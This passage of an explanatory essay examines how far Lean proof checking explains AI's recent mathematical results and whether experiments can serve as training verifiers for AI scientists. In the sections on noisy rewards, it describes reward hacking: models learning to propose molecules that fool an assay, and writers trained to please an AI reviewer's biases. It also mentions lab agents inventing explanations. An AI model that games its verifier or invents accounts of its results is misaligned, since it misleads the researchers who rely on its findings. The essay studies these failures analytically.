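Formal proof meets the first three conditions very well. It fails the last because a proof with one missing step scores 0, the same as nonsense. Wei responds that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems still gives developers a smooth measure of progress. AlphaEvolve's problems meet the last condition directly, since a method with 48 multiplications is better than one with 49. Whether formal proof meets the fourth condition depends on what we mean by quality. The kernel's result is a perfect measure of whether the proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't measure anything else.

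Wei supports his rule by noting that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved most of them. This supports the rule less than it seems to, because people seldom turn a task into a benchmark unless they can score it. Nearly every benchmark that AI systems solve will therefore be easy to verify, whatever made the systems good at it. A fairer test is to examine how much formal checking contributed to individual mathematical results.

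### Provers that write ordinary prose

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six olympiad problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the official problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose rather than Lean, within the contestants' time limit. People graded the proofs. OpenAI's model had no tools, so it couldn't have run a proof checker during the contest.

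The companies said less about training. Alexander Wei, who announced the result for OpenAI, wrote that long olympiad proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required going beyond clear-cut, verifiable rewards. He didn't explain what replaced those rewards. Google DeepMind said that its new training techniques could use more "theorem-proving data", but didn't say whether any of those data were in Lean (*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, 2025).

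At least one published system reached this level without Lean. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a prover whose rewards came from a second language model, trained on experts' marks to grade written proofs. The prover also solved five of the 2025 problems, so an exact checker isn't necessary for gold-level proofs. It isn't a handicap either, since Harmonic's Aristotle, which uses Lean in training and search, also solved five.

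The research results of 2026 follow a similar pattern. A general-purpose model produced OpenAI's unit-distance proof, and mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. In August, Anthropic reported a result about the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that a certain infinite family of zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, the work began when an employee who wasn't trained in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis and left the mathematical decisions to it. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of about 42%.

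Claude produced more than 600 initial ideas for this problem, coordinated about sixty other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens of mathematics. Human mathematicians then condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps in it. Lean appears in the account only after these steps. Someone has since proved the same bounds by a different method, which gives us a reason independent of Lean to believe the result.

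OpenAI says that its agents found their Navier–Stokes proof first, and that GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found it, formalized it afterwards. It also says that the agents could run code, so they may have used Lean to check parts of the argument along the way. OpenAI doesn't say whether they did, or what rewards it used to train the model. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also verified their related proof about the Euler equations in Lean, after about a year of work with AI agents.

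In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit complains that announcements like OpenAI's contain no information about how the company obtained the result. He wants mathematicians to adopt a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to describe the whole set-up, including the training data and prompts. Woit is mainly concerned with credit and with letting others use the same methods, but this information would also help settle what Lean contributed.

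| System or result | Form of the proof when found | Lean in training | Lean in the search | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean | yes | yes | Lean |
| Aristotle, 2025 | Lean | yes | yes | Lean |
| OpenAI's olympiad model, 2025 | prose | not disclosed | no | human graders |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | prose | not disclosed | apparently not | human graders |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 | prose | no | no | human experts |
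| Unit distance, May 2026 | prose | not disclosed | not disclosed | mathematicians |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | prose | not disclosed | not disclosed | reviewers, then Lean |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | prose | not disclosed | not disclosed | Lean; human review unfinished |

Formal certificates have become common. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that OpenAI posted its Lean proof alongside the readable one, and that several other recent AI results also came with Lean proofs. Until very recently, he writes, producing such proofs was "excruciatingly tedious". GPT-6 Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day. Easier formalization lets us have more confidence in these results, but it can't explain how they were discovered, because the check happens afterward.

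The claim that formal checking caused AI's success in mathematics is therefore too strong. It is true of AlphaProof and Aristotle, unproven for the most famous results of 2026, and false for at least one gold-level prover. A weaker claim, that exact automatic rewards of some kind were essential, is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports training a model mainly by comparing its final answers with known ones, with no Lean and no human grading of the reasoning. The model's score on an American school competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. The companies that built the prose provers had probably used similar rewards before they turned to less exact ones. If so, the models learned to reason from exact rewards, and fallible graders were then good enough to train them to write proofs.

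This supports optimism about automating empirical science, because it suggests that the training method can tolerate some error in the verifier. But written proofs are unusually easy to grade, because all the evidence is on the page. A careful enough reader can in principle find every mistake in a proof, whereas a reader of a biology paper can't tell from the page that someone mislabelled the cells.

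### A correct theorem with an incorrect proof

When Lean's role is to certify a result, the certificate has to be about the right thing. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example of how it can fail to be. Let

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1.

The theorem is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. A user offers the following proof. The roots are −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, so *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Both factors are at least zero when *x* ≥ −1, so their product is too.

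The theorem is true, but nearly everything in this proof is wrong. The claimed factorization gives −1 at *x* = 0, while *p*(0) = 1, and the factor *x* − 1 is negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The user swapped the two roots, and the correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A square is never negative, and *x* + 1 isn't negative on this range, so the theorem follows.

The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write the user's argument in Lean. It found the correct multiplicities and returned a valid proof. A proof along these lines could look like this:

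```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line that begins with `have` states the correct factorization, and `ring` checks it by algebra. That line would fail with the user's factorization. Lean checked the proof correctly and the theorem is true, but someone who saw only that "the proof compiles in Lean" would wrongly conclude that the user's proof was right.

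Bastounis and colleagues explain why we should expect this. In the usual procedure, the model writes a Lean proof, runs the checker, and revises the proof until the checker accepts it. The procedure doesn't test whether the accepted proof uses the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model has to replace it to succeed.

### Four derivatives or five?

The same researchers then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found differences. One concerns a lemma about periodic functions of two variables. Given a smooth function *F* and an operator *N* that differentiates in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1), the lemma bounds *N*⁻¹*F*, the function you get from *F* by undoing *N*.

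The bound comes from writing *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂). The lemma assumes that *F* averages to zero, so there is no wave for *k* = (0, 0). Undoing *N* means dividing each wave by a multiple of (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂. This number is never zero for the remaining waves, but it can be as small as a constant times 1/(1 + |*k*|), so the division can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |*k*|.

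Suppose we want to bound *m* derivatives of the answer and we know that *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives. Then the waves in *F* shrink at least as fast as (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m* + 4). Taking *m* derivatives costs *m* powers of |*k*|, and undoing *N* costs one more, which leaves (1 + |*k*|)^−3. The sum of these terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite, so the paper concludes that

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄,

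where ‖·‖ₘ is the largest absolute value that a function or any of its derivatives up to order *m* takes, and *C*ₘ is a constant. The Lean code instead uses a sum whose terms shrink like the fourth power of frequency. This requires one more derivative of *F*, and gives

‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅.

The Lean version is weaker because it also needs information about the fifth derivative of *F*. Anyone using the four-derivative bound in another proof couldn't cite OpenAI's Lean code as evidence for it. The difference is unlikely to threaten the main theorem, because *F* is smooth and so has derivatives of every order, including a fifth.

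A second, more substantial difference is in the proof that two solutions of the same equations must coincide. OpenAI's paper bounds a term that involves the pressure. The Lean code uses a different method to prove a different bound, which contains an extra quantity that measures how sharply the velocity changes from place to place. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every moment, while the paper's version holds only at "almost every" moment.

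Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right, so it should go through the same peer review as any other proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they don't dispute the headline result. Anders Hansen, who led the team, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code accurately represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied, in the newspaper's paraphrase, that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

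That reply is plausible, but if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only the one that almost nobody will read. Mathematicians are studying the written proof for ideas, and its correctness still depends on human readers. In *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof "on the human side".

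### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

In both the cubic and the Navier–Stokes examples, the theorem in Lean was the intended one. A worse error can occur, in which the formal theorem differs from the intended one. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) distinguish three questions that people tend to conflate when they say a computer has verified a result: whether the proof follows from the rules, whether the formal statement means what the informal question meant, and whether the result is new and important. The kernel checks only the first.

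Definitions are a common source of trouble. Bastounis and colleagues construct an example in which an author defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which

*x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such *n*, because *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0 is always a solution. The author then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and claims that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is fine, but it is about a number that doesn't exist.

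A translator can still write this in a form that Lean accepts. Lean's standard function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 by convention if the set is empty. With that function in the definition, *n* becomes 0 and *r* becomes 1, so the claim becomes 4 = 4, which Lean accepts. The convention is harmless to people who know about it, but it turns a meaningless sentence into a true one without warning.

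The researchers also prove that no algorithm can detect every case of this kind. They replace the equation above with arbitrary polynomial equations, for which no general method can decide whether the number *n* exists, even with a machine that could tell whether any computer program will eventually stop. They conclude that faithful translation in general is harder than any computational problem. This may be right as a theorem about every possible mathematical text, but it is weak evidence of how often translators will make mistakes in practice, since human mathematicians can't decide all of those cases either and still write textbooks.

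The practical record is mixed. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community soon objected. According to the discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, one reader checked a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another said that the algebraic geometry results the system had proved were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by asking other AI models.

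Human experts can also write the wrong formal statement. Kallel and El Louadi give an example from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, one of the most careful projects in the field. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18, or about 74%, of space. In the formal theorem, the density of any packing inside a ball of radius *r* is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*. A critic noticed in 2017 that this version lets the constant *c* differ between packings, whereas he thought the intended statement required one constant for all packings. The weaker version is still enough to prove the conjecture in its usual form, because *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as *r* grows, whatever *c* is. But the kernel would have accepted the proof even if the weaker version had not been enough.

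To rule out such errors, a reader who trusts the Lean kernel can ignore the proofs and check only the formal statements. For the ten results that OpenAI released in August, Kallel and El Louadi measured about 20.6 MB of Lean proofs and 55.6 KB of formal statements, so people need to check 0.26% of the total.

The remaining part is hard to read. The statements contain 218 definitions that OpenAI wrote itself, where it might have used Mathlib's, which many people have already examined. For one result about the difficulty of a computing problem, the code includes its own definition of a Turing machine. OpenAI's records describe the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", which Kallel and El Louadi take to mean that no human expert had checked these definitions. They contrast this with the unit-distance proof, for which five mathematicians published a digested and checked version on the day it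 came out.

For example, one of the August results was disputed within a day. OpenAI claimed a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns when an algebra built from a group determines the group. A critic argued that the groups in the construction lacked a property that the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the criticism, other commentators found an apparent error in it, and some suspected that a machine had written the criticism. Four weeks later the dispute was still unresolved.

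If a lemma didn't apply to the groups that OpenAI constructed, the Lean kernel would have rejected the proof. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the question is whether certain lemmas do apply, but that can't be quite right, since by their own account the formal statement includes the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. So either the critic is wrong, or the fault lies in one of the 22 definitions written for this result. Kallel and El Louadi note, for instance, that one definition considers a narrower class of representations than a reader might expect, and say that an expert must decide if this matters. Lean hasn't settled the dispute, but the disputants now need to search only a 223-line statement for an error, rather than the whole proof.

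Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine could ever take over this last task. Checking mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question would require a formal version of the question, which would itself need to be checked for faithfulness, and so on until a person makes a judgment. This shows that formal proof can't establish faithfulness, but not that the final judgment has to be human, since a language model can also read a question and a formal statement and give an opinion about whether they match.

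The opinion may even be useful. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had used for the formalization, about discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes lemma, and it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. They had told it where to look, though, and Meta's experience suggests that general checks by AI models can miss a great deal. Still, the obstacle looks like ordinary unreliability, which may improve, rather than a permanent barrier.

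Some theorem statements are also much harder to check than others. Anthropic's recent formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but a schoolchild could check the statement, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. A statement is hard to check when it depends on many technical concepts, as scientific claims usually do.

### Did OpenAI solve the wrong problem?

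Even if a formal statement matches the official question perfectly, that question may not be the one people wanted to answer. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that many experts think this happened with OpenAI's result.

The dispute is about the outside force. OpenAI's proof uses a smooth force designed very precisely to make the fluid break down, whereas most specialists had wanted to know whether a fluid could break down by itself. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but that "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

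On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears if you remove the force. According to Howlett, this means OpenAI's method can't be extended to the version without a force unless someone has a completely new idea. The proof leaves open whether some other flow could break down without a force. Fluid dynamicists now have to consider a possibility few had taken seriously, that the equations can break down but only with an outside force.

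There are good replies on OpenAI's behalf. The official problem statement has allowed a force since 2000. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Diego Córdoba, who developed the approach on which OpenAI's proof builds, argues that every fluid we know of is under some external force, so it makes sense to include one. His argument holds for forces in general, but gravity doesn't have the contrived form the proof needs.

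OpenAI gave different groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, and one group solved a version that the rules allow, so I would not call this an error by the AI system. If the question had a loophole, people put it there unknowingly 26 years earlier. But the episode shows how a powerful solver can make a small flaw in a question much more important. While progress was slow, experts could rely on a shared understanding of which version mattered, but a system that tries every version will tend to solve the easiest one first.

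The result has also taught mathematicians little so far. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says the paper "is not written for humans", but thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. An engineer would need that insight and could do very little knowing only that the theorem is true.

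Much of the argument from clean signals still holds. Given a formal statement, a proof checker can reward millions of attempts without error during training, and later give near-certainty that the stated theorem is true. We should not expect experiments to match that. But people still had to decide whether the statement meant the right thing and whether it was worth proving, and in 2026 those decisions took longer than the proofs. An empirical scientist also has to make both decisions, and then run a slower and less reliable test.

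## Can an experiment do the work of a proof checker?

An experiment can do some of a proof checker's work. If true claims pass it more often than false ones, developers can use it to train a model. But one pass leaves far more doubt than an accepted Lean proof and usually takes much longer to get.

A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the US, is a useful example because its checks are quick by the standards of experimental science. Its robots mix powders, bake them in a furnace and measure the product with X-rays to check whether it is the target material. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report that it tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day. At that rate, A-Lab would need more than six years to make the 50,000 attempts in the earlier example of a prover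 that succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

| | Proof checker | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Close to zero for the formal statement | Often 5% false positives by design, and more if something goes wrong unnoticed |
| Cost of a verdict | Usually seconds or minutes of computing | Hours to years, plus materials and equipment |
| Repeatability | The same proof gets the same result | Results vary with samples, instruments and people |
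| What a pass settles | The formal statement follows from the axioms | These samples gave this measurement under these conditions |

Better equipment would help least with the last row. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a laboratory that varied the composition and processing of thin films to find those in which positive charge moves most easily. Its measurement of each film is hard to dispute, but a good measurement doesn't establish why the film performed well, or whether the pattern holds for recipes outside the range the laboratory tried. A language model running such a laboratory could follow a correct protocol, get a real measurement and invent an explanation for it, and nothing in the experimental loop would reveal that the explanation was invented.

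The survey ranks eight kinds of check by two standards: whether passing guarantees that the claim is true, and how hard it is for a system to pass without being right. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. a proof checker
2. a program test, such as a score on held-out data
3. a physical experiment or a simulation
4. a citation to a source
5. a proxy reward, such as the score from a model trained to grade answers
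6. a human expert's judgment
7. agreement among AI agents, or their logs
8. the model's opinion of its own work

Only the first level guarantees truth. From the second level down, a wrong mechanism can still produce the right number. The survey finds that much of the research on AI scientists relies on the fifth level or below. Nine systems in its sample ran a closed loop, but independent physical experiments had validated only one of those loops, that of CAMEO, which searches for new materials and predates language-model agents. The sample consists mostly of computational research, though, so it is weak evidence of how often laboratories check their own systems.

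This ranking is a good guide to which checks are hard to cheat, but a worse one to which are informative about nature. It puts simulations on the same level as physical experiments, although a simulation can only work out the consequences of equations that someone put into it. It also puts human experts three levels below experiments, but in A-Lab's case human experts found the mistakes in the experiment's automated analysis.

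### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose a laboratory's test passes 5% of false hypotheses (its false-positive rate) and 80% of true ones (its power). If the laboratory tests 1,000 hypotheses and 1 in 10 is true, the test passes 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 hypotheses that pass, or 64%, are true.

In general, if *h* is the share of hypotheses that are true, *a* the chance that a false one passes and *b* the chance that a true one fails, then the share of passes that are true is

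*h*(1 − *b*) / [*h*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*a*].

A proof checker's *a* is practically zero, so nearly every pass is correct however small *h* is. For an experiment, the chance that a pass is correct depends heavily on *h*, which may be very low for a system that generates hypotheses in bulk. The next table starts with 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 in 1,000 is true, and each later round retests only those that passed the previous one.

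| | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| After one pass | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| After two passes | 6.4 | about 25 | 20% |
| After three passes | 5.1 | about 1.2 | 80% |

Every surviving hypothesis has now been through three experiments instead of one. Because the laboratory repeats the test only on hypotheses that have passed, the total number of experiments rises by 5%, to about 10,540. But nearly half of the true hypotheses have dropped out, so the number of experiments per surviving true hypothesis rises from 1,250 to about 2,060. A-Lab would need more than three months to run 2,060 experiments. If each round took a growing season and the laboratory had to run all three at once on every hypothesis, it would need about 5,900 experiments per surviving true hypothesis.

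Better hypotheses would be a cheaper solution. If 1 in 10 of a model's suggestions were right, rather than 1 in 1,000, the share of hypotheses passing a single experiment that are true would rise from 1.6% to 64%. Strong reasoning could speed up an experimental science in this way without replacing any experiments. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a heat-resistant or otherwise durable material in which agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations reduce them to 40, the laboratory chooses six to make, and only two fit into the instrument's schedule. The simulations help only if they are accurate for such materials, and somebody has to establish that by measurement.

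The 80% figure also assumes that the three tests are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the false hypotheses passes every time, because something about those samples causes the same measurement error each time. The overall false-positive rate can still be 5%. But after three passes, about 100 false hypotheses remain alongside the 5 true ones, so only about 5% of the survivors are true, and repeating the test lowers this share further. Someone has to recognize that the laboratory needs a different kind of test.

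### Training on a verdict that is sometimes wrong

A developer who uses experiments to train a model has an easier problem, because the developer doesn't need to know whether any particular claim is true. It is enough if the model's average reward rises when it is right more often. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, with *a* and *b* as before. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong one with probability *a*, so the expected reward is

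*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*.

The reward rises with *p* as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. For the test above, the reward is 0.05 + 0.75*p*, so the test may still push training in the right direction even when 98% of its passes are false.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a whole training run under a common method, in which a language model makes several attempts at a problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this analysis, the outcome depends on the sign of *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. If *J* is positive, wrong answers gradually die out. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Errors in the verifier therefore change how fast the model learns, but not where it ends up, unless they are large enough to make *J* zero or negative. To test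 this, the researchers trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted its grades. Its accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when *J* was negative.

In their model, the speed of learning is proportional to *J*/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the reward. With our test, an AI model that is already right half the time learns at about 76% of the speed it would with a perfect checker, and one that is right once in 1,000 attempts learns at about 11%. Random errors therefore slow learning most on very hard problems, where a prover gains most from exact checking. Slower learning also requires more attempts, each of which is an experiment that somebody has to pay for.

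Developers can partly correct for a checker's errors. If they know the rate at which it accepts wrong answers (*a*) and the rate at which it rejects right ones (*b*), they can subtract *a* from every reward and divide by 1 − *a* − *b*, which makes the reward right on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction of this kind and another that requires only *b*. It reports that both improved training and that the second was more stable when errors were frequent. An experimenter testing a new kind of claim may not know either rate.

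The evidence from training runs is also less clear than the formula suggests. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which language models improved on benchmarks even though their rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. The gains depended on the starting model. So a rising score doesn't prove that the model learned from the verifier's judgments.

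Systematic errors are much more dangerous than random ones. If the verifier passes wrong answers at random, training has no pattern to reinforce. But suppose a drug company trains a model to propose molecules that block a protein, using a test that gives off light when a molecule works. Real blockers pass 80% of the time, and most useless molecules pass 5% of the time. About 1 useless molecule in 100 glows by itself, and those pass 95% of the time, so training can teach the model to propose molecules that glow instead of molecules that block the protein.

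At first, *a* is only about 6% and *J* is about 0.74, so this looks like a good verifier. But training makes glowing molecules more common, because they get more reward than real blockers. As they replace other wrong answers, *a* rises towards 95% and *J* falls below zero. The model ends up very good at proposing molecules that glow, which doesn't require it to understand that it is cheating.

The same can happen when an AI model judges the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that if developers train one model to write papers that another model rates highly, they will be training the writer to satisfy the reviewer's biases. Confident phrasing or a familiar structure could raise the score without making the papers more correct. An experiment is harder to game than a reviewer, but it can also be biased, as the glowing molecules show.

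### Which assumption failed?

So far we have assumed that every hypothesis is either true or false and that an experiment tests one at a time. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can never test a hypothesis in isolation. To predict a result from it, they also need other assumptions, for example that the instrument works and the sample is pure. If the predicted result doesn't occur, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone doesn't identify which. By contrast, when Lean rejects a proof, its error message identifies the step that failed.

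In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may not do for science what it has done for mathematics and coding. He points out that it can take decades or centuries to establish which of two theories is better, and that even then experiments don't definitively rule out the alternatives. He concludes that a training loop for big conceptual breakthroughs would be hard to build.

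His best evidence is how astronomers explained the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. In the 1840s Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was affecting Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury's elliptical orbit was also turning by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit without another planet.

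The two inferences had the same form and used the same theory, so an AI system that learned from Neptune to look for hidden planets would have been wrong about Mercury. A verifier that rewarded only a good fit to the orbit would also have wrongly accepted Vulcan, because a planet of suitable mass and position would have accounted for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds.

A proof checker wouldn't have helped either. Cornelio and colleagues argue that training like AlphaProof's can't extend broadly to the natural sciences, partly because those sciences have no agreed set of axioms. They do describe systems, such as AI-Descartes, that find formulas that fit the data and then use a theorem prover to check whether the formulas follow from known physics. This check is useful when the known physics is right. But Vulcan's existence was a reasonable conclusion from Newtonian physics, and a formal derivation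 would only have made it look more certain.

However, deciding what a failure meant was the slow part of these stories. Once Le Verrier had said where to look, an observatory in Berlin took one night to check for a planet near that spot. The Vulcan hypothesis was harder to settle because, as Dwarkesh Patel points out, a defender of Newton could say that the planet was too small to see or hidden by dust. But if someone predicted that Vulcan would cross the Sun on a certain day, observers could refute that prediction the same day.

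Mercury is also a counterexample to his argument, even for great theories. General relativity gave the missing 43 arcseconds as soon as Einstein worked out what it implied for Mercury, and the observations he used were already decades old. Astronomers had lacked only the theory, so a system that could have proposed it in 1880 would have passed this test immediately. Passing would not have proved the theory, but it would have been strong evidence for it.

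So Patel's argument applies mainly to some choices between theories. It doesn't rule out AI systems learning from tests of routine claims, such as that a drug lowers blood pressure, which a trial can test in months. Duhem's problem also applies to routine claims, but usually in a milder form. If the drug seems not to work, the researchers can check separately whether patients took it and whether the blood-pressure monitors were accurate. They have tested most of these assumptions many times, so they rarely have to question the whole theory of circulation.

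Checking the instruments is harder when the phenomenon is new. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenter's regress. His main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, which could have meant that their detectors were worse than Weber's or that his result was a mistake. Physicists couldn't tell which detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and they couldn't know that without a good detector.

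Collins thought that argument and social negotiation, rather than the experiments alone, broke the circle. His critics replied that physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. The reply is good, but it assumes the artificial signal resembles the real one closely enough. Most physicists had rejected Weber's claim by the late 1970s, and the detection they eventually accepted, in 2015, required a far more sensitive instrument.

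A proof checker doesn't have this regress, because people can test it on proofs already known to be valid or invalid, and it applies the same rules to a new theorem. The regress is also manageable in most laboratory work, because researchers have instruments they already trust, though they can still disagree about whether an instrument's software is good enough for a particular claim.

### A-Lab's 41 new materials

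The dispute about A-Lab concerned a routine question about what was in the powder that came out of the furnace. In November 2023, the team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted, in a Nature paper then titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

A-Lab uses X-ray diffraction to check whether it has made the target material. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compares the measured pattern with those of candidate structures. Then, in a procedure called Rietveld refinement, it adjusts a model of the powder until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, A-Lab counts the attempt as a success. If not, an algorithm chooses another recipe.

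Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon used X to point out serious problems, and then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton and others in a full analysis. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concludes that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. By their count, 36 syntheses had been claimed as full successes, and they found at least one problem in 35 of them.

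| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the product was the predicted ordered compound and not a known disordered one | 24 |
| Very poor fit between model and data | 18 |
| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how the atoms are ordered. In a crystal that contains magnesium and nickel, the two kinds of atom may alternate in a fixed pattern or occupy the same positions at random. A-Lab's targets came from a database that contains only fixed patterns, because random arrangements are hard to calculate. Many of the "new" materials were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form, and A-Lab probably made the disordered form.

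For one oxide of lead, tin and antimony, the two versions have almost identical diffraction patterns, because tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays about equally. Repeating the measurement wouldn't have helped distinguish them, even if the instrument worked perfectly.

The critics also object that A-Lab looked for evidence that the target was present without adequately considering whether known compounds could explain the same pattern. A chemist who claims a new material has to rule those out.

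Ceder responded in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that A-Lab had made the compounds. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt" that a human could do a better refinement, but he said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim fits an engineering project, but the paper had also claimed dozens of discoveries.

Nature published a formal correction in 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it was in the platform's training data. They then reanalysed the other 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis. The corrected paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets and has "inorganic" in its title instead of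 "novel". (These 36 aren't the same set as the 36 in the critics' analysis.)

The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. With this definition, the paper answers much of the criticism about identification but concedes the point about novelty. A-Lab's automated test seems fairly reliable for judging whether the lab made its target, with 36 of 40 confirmed. If the critics are right, the test gave no indication of whether the material was new. An experiment's error rate therefore depends on which claim we use the result to support. A developer who rewarded a model for passing A-Lab's test would have trained it to make compounds from a list of targets, whether or not they were new.

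Autonomous laboratories may still be able to identify new materials. Programmers can teach the software about disorder, and Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World that AI systems will need such training before they can analyse these patterns properly. But outside chemists found this weakness, which A-Lab hadn't discovered during its 17 days of experiments, and the published count took more than two years to change.

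### When a computer can score the science

Many empirical questions don't require a new experiment for every attempt. If researchers have already collected the data, a computer can score a program by how well it predicts data that the program hasn't seen. This scoreable proxy makes part of an empirical science look much more like mathematics, because a computer can check each attempt.

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes ERA, a Google system that works this way. ERA revises and scores programs much as AlphaEvolve does, but it also looks for useful ideas in outside sources and combines them.

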